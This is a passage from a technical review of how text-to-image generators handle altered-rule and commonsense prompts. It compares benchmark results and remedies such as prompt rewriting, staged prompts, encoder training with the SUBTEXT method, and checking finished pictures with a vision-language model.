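| Bagel | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

All 14 generators scored lower when the rule changed, and lower still when the prompt left out the outcome. The other judge, Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same pattern, scoring SANA 1.5 at 0.75, 0.30 and 0.17 and Nano Banana Pro at 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67.

The prompts in the second column describe the outcome, so a failure to infer it can't explain the drop from the first column. If the prompt states that the person is walking on the water and the picture shows someone waist-deep, the generator has failed to follow an instruction. The most likely reason is that its learned prior favors ordinary outcomes. For SANA 1.5, the drop between the two columns is 0.47, and leaving out the outcome lowers the score by only another 0.12.

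The scoring exaggerates this first drop in two ways. The threshold turns some altered-rule scores into zeros. The researchers also instructed Qwen3-VL to be balanced about ordinary pictures but "strict, adversarial" about altered-rule ones, after finding that it sometimes gave high scores to ordinary-looking pictures that ignored the altered rule.

Neither seems to explain most of the drop. SANA 1.5 averaged 0.82 on ordinary pictures, so at most 36% of them can have scored below 0.5. If those scenarios would otherwise have gone as well as the rest, its stated-outcome score without the threshold would be at most $0.35/0.64 \approx 0.55$, still far below 0.82. Gemini's instructions for altered pictures were milder, telling it to overlook small flaws, yet SANA 1.5's score dropped almost as much with Gemini as the judge.

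The drop from the second column to the third bears on inference. It is a cleaner comparison because both prompts call for the same result, the judge has the same instructions, and the threshold removes the same scenarios. Nano Banana Pro kept 88% of its stated-outcome score when it had to work out the result, GPT-Image-1.5 kept 76%, SANA 1.5 kept 66% and Bagel kept 55%. These percentages are more informative than the differences, because a score that has already fallen to 0.35 can't fall much further. They don't show whether a generator failed to work out the result or worked it out but didn't use it.

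Bagel's results suggest that reasoning in text before generating an image helps with more than inferring the outcome. Over five repeats with different starting noise, this reasoning raised Bagel's average score from 0.17 to 0.29 when the prompt left the outcome unstated, and from 0.30 to 0.44 when the prompt stated the outcome and left little to infer. Perhaps the reasoning text described the unusual picture in more detail, which would make the generator less likely to produce the usual one.

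Like the other benchmarks, CF-World has no drawings by people for comparison, and someone who has forgotten what surface tension is would also draw the pool wrong. A generator that relies on familiar patterns can still be good enough for most commissions, since its pictures of iced water look right regardless of how it produced them.

### Symbols, rare pairs and rephrased nouns

The researchers ran three follow-up tests on the ten open generators. The first used 198 prompts that apply 33 rules to abstract symbols, so that a familiar object's usual appearance could not influence the picture. An altered rule might make gravity point left, right or up. The ten generators averaged 0.38 with the real rules and 0.33 with the altered ones. SANA 1.5 scored 0.31 with the real rules and 0.30 with the altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both.

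*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* presents the generators' poor results as a difficulty with following altered rules. I think the weakness is more general, because they did almost as badly with the real rules. SANA 1.5 scored 0.82 on ordinary scenes but only 0.31 on real rules applied to symbols, which suggests that it got many of the ordinary scenes right by repeating familiar patterns rather than applying the rules. The comparison is rough, however, because the two tests use different items and scoring.

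The second test kept the ordinary rules but used 113 pairs of things that seldom appear together, each matched with a common pair. The generators scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs. They all did worse on the rare pairs, though not badly, scoring between 0.80 and 0.90.

In the third test, the researchers replaced the names of key objects or attributes in the stated-outcome prompts with descriptions. For example, "a candle" might become "a stick of wax with a wick". All ten generators improved, by 0.01 to 0.09, with FLUX.2-dev gaining the most (from 0.42 to 0.51). A familiar noun appears with many similar pictures in training, so it probably evokes the usual picture more strongly than a description does. The longer wording may also have helped by itself. The gains are small, so the names seem to account for only a little of the prior's effect.

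### Prompts that conflict with learned associations

A prompt can conflict with a generator's learned prior without changing any rule. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, CVPR 2026) defines a contextual contradiction between concepts $A$ and $B$ as a case where the model associates $A$ with a third concept $C$ that is incompatible with $B$. In the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model associates the animals with night, which is incompatible with midday. The generator's first denoising steps already produced a night scene with a moon.

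The researchers looked for the cause in attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences. The word "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had much more influence there, and the picture showed the woman with a pen.

Their remedy is to change the prompt during denoising, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the usual associations don't determine the layout. A language model, GPT-4o, finds the conflict and writes up to three prompts for different stages of the drawing. To get a lion doing a handstand, the generator receives these prompts over 50 steps:

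- Steps 1 to 4: a man doing a handstand in the park
- Steps 5 and 6: a man in a lion costume doing the same
- Steps 7 to 50: a lion doing a handstand in the park

The same method works for a coin floating on water. The generator starts with a floating leaf, so it has already placed a small object on the surface when it receives the word "coin".

Huberman and colleagues tested this on two generators, with GPT-4o as the judge. The scale runs from 20 to 100:

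| Prompts | FLUX.1-dev | With staged prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | With staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops!, 500 scenes that defy common sense | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 100 hard prompts from Whoops! | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench, 40 new prompts | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

In a separate study, 61 people preferred the staged version to plain FLUX.1-dev for accuracy in 81% of comparisons. The gain on the 100 hard prompts may be partly luck, because a second attempt at prompts chosen for their difficulty tends to go better anyway. The gain of 8 or 9 points on the 40 new prompts is probably a better estimate of the method's effect. The method made almost no difference on simple, ordinary prompts.

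This is useful evidence about the cause, because the generators did not change and the last prompt still described the strange scene. The generators could evidently draw many of these scenes once the usual associations no longer controlled the early steps. The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* attributes 63.3% of the remaining failures to badly chosen substitutes and 33.3% to the generator's limits, such as being unable to draw a compass with the wrong letters. The method also failed to produce a six-fingered glove when the prompt requested one.

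### Whether strange pictures are simply harder to draw

One could object that a generator might do badly in altered worlds because strange pictures are hard to draw, whether or not it understands the rule. If strangeness alone were the problem, all strange changes should be about equally hard. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, provide some relevant figures, although they were studying models that interpret pictures. To make test material, they had Gemini edit pictures so that one feature was unusual, and kept a picture only if two people independently found it correct and clear:

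| Unusual feature | Pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 90.2% |
| Color of an animal | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 36.4% |

Gemini drew unusual colors far more reliably than unusual numbers, although a pink raven is arguably as strange as a dog with five legs. The difficulty seems to depend on what changes. Numbers and positions also cause trouble in ordinary pictures. The figures measure drawing ability only roughly, because people also rejected pictures for blur or ambiguity, and there is no matching table for ordinary pictures.

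The objection is therefore partly right. When an altered rule calls for an unusual number or arrangement of things, some of CF-World's first drop probably comes from the difficulty of drawing it. But strangeness alone probably doesn't account for a drop as large as 0.47, given the scores for rare pairs and the gains from staged prompts.

A judge can also give the usual answer instead of the one the picture shows, like the vision-language model that reported five fingers on a six-fingered hand. Wang and colleagues tested the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which was also a judge for CF-World. Giving it 16 worked examples before each question raised its accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones, so it had often been able to detect the unusual feature but had still given the usual answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that wrong answers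 about altered pictures often matched the usual case. Showing the model the original picture for comparison did not reliably help.

A judge with this tendency would sometimes reject a correct altered picture, making the generators look worse than they are. CF-World reduces this risk by specifying what the judge should look for. On 1,000 of its pictures, Qwen3-VL agreed fairly well with two human raters (weighted kappa 0.76, compared with 0.85 between the raters), though agreement was lower for altered rules (about 0.70). Judging errors may therefore add to the drop, but they are unlikely to be its main cause.

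### Results on newer models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, tested some successors to the strongest generators in CF-World. The tests, run in October, used RISEBench++, a benchmark of 1,000 editing tasks. The model must edit one or more pictures as instructed. A task counts as solved only if the result gets full marks for reasoning, preserving the rest of the picture and visual quality.

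These are the percentages of tasks solved with English instructions:

| Model | Counterfactual | Changes over time | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 72.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.0 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 25.5 |

Counterfactual tasks were about as hard for the leading models as tasks about time and cause. Some counterfactual tasks involve correcting an anomaly, where a model's learned prior helps. But GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst also solved 71.4% of those that required imagining a changed rule or fact, which a model seems unlikely to manage by relying on that prior alone.

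The result doesn't show that the drop in CF-World has disappeared. RISEBench++ has only 100 counterfactual tasks, so sampling error could move a score of 72% by about 9 points either way. Its categories also contain different scenes, whereas CF-World compares three versions of the same scene. Counterfactual tasks may also be easier in editing, because the original picture already supplies the objects and layout.

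Yang and colleagues also tested how much a weaker model improves when another model does the reasoning. FLUX.2 Klein 9B, an open model, solved 17% of the counterfactual tasks by itself and 51% when GPT-5.1 worked out what the edited picture should show and wrote the instructions. So for many of these tasks, the open model could draw the result but had not inferred it from the original instruction.

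## Experiments that supply the missing fact

If adding "unlit" to a prompt about an unpowered bulb corrects the image, the generator could already draw a dark bulb. Several research teams have compared prompts with and without the missing fact, and some have tried to get the same improvement without adding words to the prompt.

### Stating the facts in the prompt

*KnowVis* includes a small experiment on 240 of its single-fact cases. The researchers rewrote each prompt as a direct visual instruction that supplied the relevant facts, and the pass rate rose from 0.271 to 0.408. This removed about a fifth of the failures:

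$$\frac{0.408-0.271}{1-0.271}\approx 0.19$$

The effect varied with how much the original prompt left the generator to work out:

| What the original prompt does | Cases | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, rewritten | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the concept | 199 | 0.296 | 0.432 | 19% |
| Describes a situation and leaves the fact to be recalled | 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 50% |
| Requires reasoning | 38 | 0.132 | 0.263 | 15% |

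The unpowered bulb belongs in the second row, where rewriting removed half of the failures. That row is almost worthless as evidence. *KnowVis* gives the rates but not the number of cases in each group. If each prompt produced one picture, the counts in the table are the only ones that fit those rates, and the second row's pass rate doubled because two pictures passed instead of one.

The overall result is more reliable. The judge in *KnowVis* misses some errors, but correcting for its known error rates would only raise the share of failures removed from 19% to about 21%.

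The researchers call the experiment preliminary because rewriting the prompt also changes what the generator has to do. A longer, more explicit prompt contains more instructions to follow, and its wording may help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. The researchers plan to test matched pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they state the fact.

With rewritten prompts, 59% of the pictures still failed. A single wrong item out of about six was enough to fail a picture. Some of these failures were probably drawing errors, but the rewritten prompt may also have left out something that the checklist required.

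### Rewriting thousands of prompts

Abdulrahman and colleagues tested prompt rewriting on about 13,300 prompts from 13 benchmarks. They separated reasoning prompts, where the picture depends on something unstated, from prompts that only need more detail. They used Qwen3-VL, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to rewrite the prompts and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator from 2024, to produce the pictures. An automatic judge checked each picture against a list of requirements.

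Rewriting the prompts raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8% on the reasoning prompts, but only from 69.3% to 72.1% on the detail prompts. It removed 21% of the unmet requirements on the reasoning prompts and 9% on the detail prompts. Rewriting made the wording clearer in both groups, so most of the gain on reasoning prompts probably came from content the rewriter inferred. DALL-E 3 had also done better on Commonsense-T2I with rewriting than without it.

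Few pictures met every requirement. On the reasoning prompts, the share of pictures that met them all rose from 11.9% to 20.1%. The researchers checked their AI judge mainly against other AI models rather than people, and it agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 86% of the requirements for the reasoning prompts.

Smaller rewriters helped much less. With the same generator, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL achieved 66% of the larger model's gain on reasoning prompts, and a 2-billion-parameter version achieved only 14%. Many of the failures with the smallest rewriter therefore came from what it added or failed to add, not from the drawing. Even the largest rewriter might do better with different instructions. The researchers told it to clarify the prompt's requirements and not to invent scene details, but they didn't specifically ask it to work out what the prompt implied.

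A rewrite can also cause an error by naming something that shouldn't appear, and the rewrite for the winter cherry tree includes "no blossoms". *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that five open generators still drew the unwanted thing for 34% to 64% of the prompts that ruled it out. GPT-Image-1.5 could leave something out when told to. With an open generator, adding "bare branches" is therefore probably safer than adding "no blossoms".

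### Training the text encoder to carry the implied words

The 32-billion-parameter rewriter increased the time per picture from 4.3 to about 7 seconds. To avoid this delay, Abdulrahman and colleagues developed SUBTEXT, which trains the text encoder so that the plain prompt has much the same effect as the rewritten one. Training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged.

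The rewriter first rewrites 65,600 training prompts. Training on "a cherry tree in winter" then works like this:

1. The encoder turns the plain prompt into numbers, and the denoising network starts drawing from random noise.
2. At each of ten steps, the network predicts how to change the unfinished picture. It also makes a second prediction for the same unfinished picture, this time using the rewritten prompt with its bare branches and snow.
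3. The training program adjusts the encoder so that the prediction from the plain prompt moves closer to the one from the rewrite.

The network's prediction is called a velocity, so the penalty for the difference is the velocity loss. Let $p$ be the plain prompt, $p'$ the rewrite, and $z_k$ the unfinished picture at step $k$, with a share of noise $\sigma_k$. The loss over $K$ steps is

$$L_{\text{vel}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\,\lVert v(z_k,\sigma_k,E(p))-v(z_k,\sigma_k,\bar{E}(p'))\rVert^2$$

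where $v$ is the denoising network, $E$ is the encoder in training, $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of it, and $w_k$ sets the importance of each step.

With only this loss, the encoder recovered 93% of the rewriter's gain on detail prompts but only 20% on reasoning prompts. The researchers' explanation is that an encoder produces one list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and the prompt has no token for "bare", so the encoder has to fit that information into the numbers for words such as "tree" and "winter".

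They therefore gave the encoder 96 extra positions after the prompt, called slots, which the denoising network reads in the same way as words. A second loss, the set-matching loss, trains the slots to carry the implied words:

1. The program lists the content words that the rewrite adds, such as "bare", "snow-covered" and "branches".
2. The original encoder turns these words into numbers, using the whole rewrite as context.
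3. The program assigns each word to a different slot, choosing the assignment with the smallest total mismatch.
4. It adjusts the encoder to make each slot more like its assigned word.

For $M$ added words with encodings $t_m$ and assigned slots $s_{\pi(m)}$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{set}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(1-\cos(s_{\pi(m)},t_m)\big)$$

The program converts both lists of numbers into the form the denoising network reads, then computes the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing to the loss. For this generator, training minimizes $L_{\text{vel}}+0.027\,L_{\text{set}}$. The researchers chose the weight of 0.027 so that both losses would affect the encoder equally strongly at the start.

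These are the shares of requirements met, with the share of the rewriter's gain in parentheses:

| Method | Reasoning prompts | Detail prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.7% | 69.3% |
| Rewritten prompt | 50.8% (100%) | 72.1% (100%) |
| Velocity loss only | 40.3% (20%) | 71.9% (93%) |
| Set-matching loss only | 40.2% (19%) | 68.9% (−13%) |
| Both losses | 43.0% (41%) | 72.4% (110%) |

The two losses together recovered about twice as much of the reasoning gain as either did alone. To test whether the generator used the slots' content, the researchers fed slots from a different prompt to the network. The reasoning score fell 5.2 points below the trained encoder's score without its trained slots. The generator was therefore responding to what the slots contained, not just benefiting from extra space.

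The denoising network never changed, so it could already draw whatever the new encoder led it to draw. Whether the encoder already had the facts is less certain, because it might have learned some from the rewrites. However, the researchers had removed synthetic training prompts that required the same inference as a test prompt, and the encoder still did better on the test prompts. This suggests that it already had many of the facts and learned to pass them on.

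SUBTEXT also worked on two newer generators that use language models as text encoders. It recovered 38% of the rewriter's reasoning gain on FLUX.2-klein and 58% on Qwen-Image-2.1. With plain prompts, Qwen-Image-2.1 met only 42.0% of the reasoning requirements, not much more than the older Stable Diffusion model did. A better language model in the encoder evidently helps little if it only encodes the prompt.

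The remaining gap is large. Giving the encoder four times as many trainable weights didn't close it, although the researchers think longer training might help. The gap may also remain because the rewriter can work through several steps in text, whereas the encoder processes the prompt only once. Converting 10 pm in Dubai to early afternoon in New York may take more than one pass. SUBTEXT can also learn the rewriter's mistakes.

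### Reasoning in text before drawing

The text encoder in Qwen-Image, an earlier model, is the language model Qwen2.5-VL, so it can also generate text. Kou and colleagues trained this encoder to reason about the prompt and rewrite it before encoding the result. This setup is a better test of whether a system contains a fact but fails to apply it, because no outside model supplies the fact when the system generates an image.

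In the first of two training stages, the researchers collected 7,000 prompts that required world knowledge and had Gemini 2.5 write the reasoning and a rewritten prompt for each. The encoder learned to imitate these examples.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model writes several different lines of reasoning, and the denoising network draws several pictures from each. A line of reasoning receives the average score of its pictures, based on how well they match the meaning of the original prompt. Training then compares this average, $R_j$, with the averages for the other lines of reasoning:

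$$\hat{A}_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If $\hat{A}_j$ is positive, training makes the language model more likely to reason that way. The denoising network learns from its individual pictures by a similar method, with additional scores for beauty and physical consistency.

These are the results at each stage:

| Stage | WISE | T2I-ReasonBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
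| Plain prompt | 0.61 | 57.8% |
| Reasoning without training | 0.65 | 60.9% |
| After training on examples | 0.74 | 66.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 68.3% |

If every picture looked perfect and got the fact either right or wrong, the WISE scores would mean that the share of correct pictures rose from 44% to 70%. Simply asking the model to reason helped only a little. The 7,000 examples helped more. They may have taught the model some new facts, but they probably mostly taught it to turn what it knew into visible details, because they are unlikely to have covered most of the facts in WISE, which has 25 subject areas.

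Some facts were missing or wrong in the language model itself. It sometimes named dumplings as a traditional food for China's Dragon Boat Festival in its reasoning, and reinforcement learning penalized such answers. Chemistry remained the weakest subject on WISE, although its score rose from 0.35 to 0.66. It is unclear how much of the last improvement came from better reasoning, because the denoising network was also learning.

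### Changing the denoising network

*EruDiff* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the denoising network to supply the missing fact. Its main training set consists of 10,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the first prompt implies a fact and the second states what the picture should show. One pair links Albert Einstein's favorite musical instrument to a violin. The network learns to respond to the first prompt as an unmodified copy of itself responds to the second.

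Training the network only to make this link damaged its ability to draw Einstein. The researchers therefore devoted about a fifth of the training to prompts that needed no inference, including short ones such as "Albert Einstein", so that the network would keep drawing them as before.

After this training, FLUX.1-dev's score on WISE rose from 0.50 to 0.64. For Science-T2I, a test of scientific phenomena, the researchers instead trained the generator on prompts from the test's own training set. Its score rose from 23.31 to 33.70, slightly above the 32.90 that the unmodified generator scored when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. Guo and colleagues attribute this advantage to another part of the training, which used bad pictures generated from explicit prompts as examples to avoid. This part addresses errors that remain even when the prompt states the fact.

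It is unclear whether it is better to train the encoder or the denoising network this way. When Abdulrahman and colleagues trained the denoising network on their own data with only the velocity loss, it recovered 31% of the rewriter's reasoning gain. The encoder recovered 20% with the same loss, and SUBTEXT recovered 41%. They didn't run *EruDiff*'s method on the same data.

### Checking the finished picture

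All these methods try to get the fact into the system before it finishes drawing. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) instead has a vision-language model check generated pictures, and changes the generator according to the answers. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the prompt and writes a question about what the picture should show. For a straw in a glass of water, the question is whether the straw looks bent.
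2. The generator draws a picture, and a vision-language model estimates the probability that the answer is "Yes".
3. The training program works backward through the vision-language model and the picture to find changes in the generator's weights that would raise this probability.
4. It repeats this up to 100 times, with different starting noise, then uses the changed generator to draw the final picture.

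For a one-word answer, the loss is $-\log P(\text{Yes})$. It is 0 if the vision-language model assigns a probability of 100% to the straw looking bent, and about 2.3 if it assigns 10%. The changed weights are specific to the prompt, so each new prompt needs its own training, which takes up to three minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers compared checking with prompt expansion, in which GPT-4o adds details to the prompt before drawing. These are the percentages correct on Commonsense-T2I, with GPT-4o as the judge:

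| Method | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Plain prompt with checking | 44.5% | 41.5% |
| Expanded prompt | 50.7% | 44.2% |
| Expanded prompt with checking | 62.0% | 58.2% |

In *Dual-Process Image Generation*, prompt expansion alone did better on average than checking alone on both generators, which doesn't support the paper's argument that common sense needs checking more than suggestion. Checking alone won in only two of the ten comparisons by subject, on everyday items for FLUX.1-schnell and on human practices for FLUX.1-dev. Using both worked best, and checking removed about a quarter of the failures that remained after expansion.

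Expansion can fail because the expanded prompt adds details that conflict with the correct answer, or because the generator draws something else even when the prompt states the right fact. Checking helps in both cases.

How much the check helps depends on its questions. GPT-4o's questions captured the right inference 82% of the time, and checking with them improved the score by about 20 points. With questions based on the benchmark's own answers, the improvement rose to about 28 points. Checking then did slightly better than expansion on FLUX.1-schnell, but the comparison is unfair because the prompt expander didn't have those answers.

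The vision-language model can also miss errors. Its judgments matched a person's on about 81% of 1,200 pictures. If it counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand, its feedback would not correct the error. The generator can satisfy a question in an unintended way. In a test where a red line indicated how thick a cartoon's outlines should be, the generator sometimes turned the outlines red.

These results are weaker evidence about the causes of errors than corrections made by rewriting the prompt. The method changes the image generator itself, so a correct picture afterward doesn't show that the original generator could have drawn it.

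Another approach leaves the generator unchanged, looks for errors that recur across many pictures, and revises the prompt accordingly. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) gives examples in which this worked better than ordinary prompt expansion, some of them with prompts containing numbers or the word "without". The method used a budget of 2,000 runs of the denoising network, while an ordinary picture needs a few dozen at most.

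### Costs and remaining errors

The scores above come from different generators and tests, so they can't be used to rank all the methods. Their costs and weaknesses are easier to compare:

| Where it acts | Method | Cost | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Separate 32-billion-parameter rewriter | 64% more time per picture | Wrong inferences, and results the generator can't draw |
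| Prompt and denoising network | Reasoning by Kou and colleagues | Two stages of training, and text to write before each picture | Facts missing from the language model |
| Text encoder | SUBTEXT by Abdulrahman and colleagues | 42 hours of training on one H100 processor, then 1% more time per picture | More than half of the reasoning errors that a rewriter would fix |
| Denoising network | *EruDiff* by Guo and colleagues | Training on 10,000 prompt pairs, then no extra step | Facts it didn't learn, and possible damage to other knowledge |
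| After drawing | *Dual-Process Image Generation* | Up to three minutes for each new prompt | Errors that the checker can't see |

Rewriting is the obvious first choice for someone who wants a few correct pictures, because it needs no training. The delay it adds matters more to a company with many users. SUBTEXT saves about 2.7 seconds per picture compared with the large rewriter, so the time saved would equal its training time after roughly 56,000 pictures. But its pictures would also contain more errors than the large rewriter's.

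Companies can combine methods. Giving the large model's rewrites to the encoder trained with SUBTEXT raised the share of reasoning requirements met from 50.8% to 53.0%. Commercial reasoning modes also use text to work out some of the missing facts.

The best remedy also depends on what is missing. Rewriting the prompt suits the winter cherry tree, because "bare branches" is easy to put into words, but it is less suitable for positions. In Cazzaniga's clock test, describing the hands worked no better than giving the time in digits, while a drawing of the dials helped a great deal. Extra fingers may be errors in rendering an ordinary hand rather than a sign that the prompt lacks information. The anatomy training by Li and colleagues, which contrasted correct and faulty body parts, addresses such errors more directly than adding "five fingers" to the prompt.

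A rewriter could work out the month's length and first weekday, but it wouldn't prevent smudged or repeated dates, so a calendar probably also needs better drawing or a check of the finished page. None of these experiments measured how often that combination produces a correct calendar.
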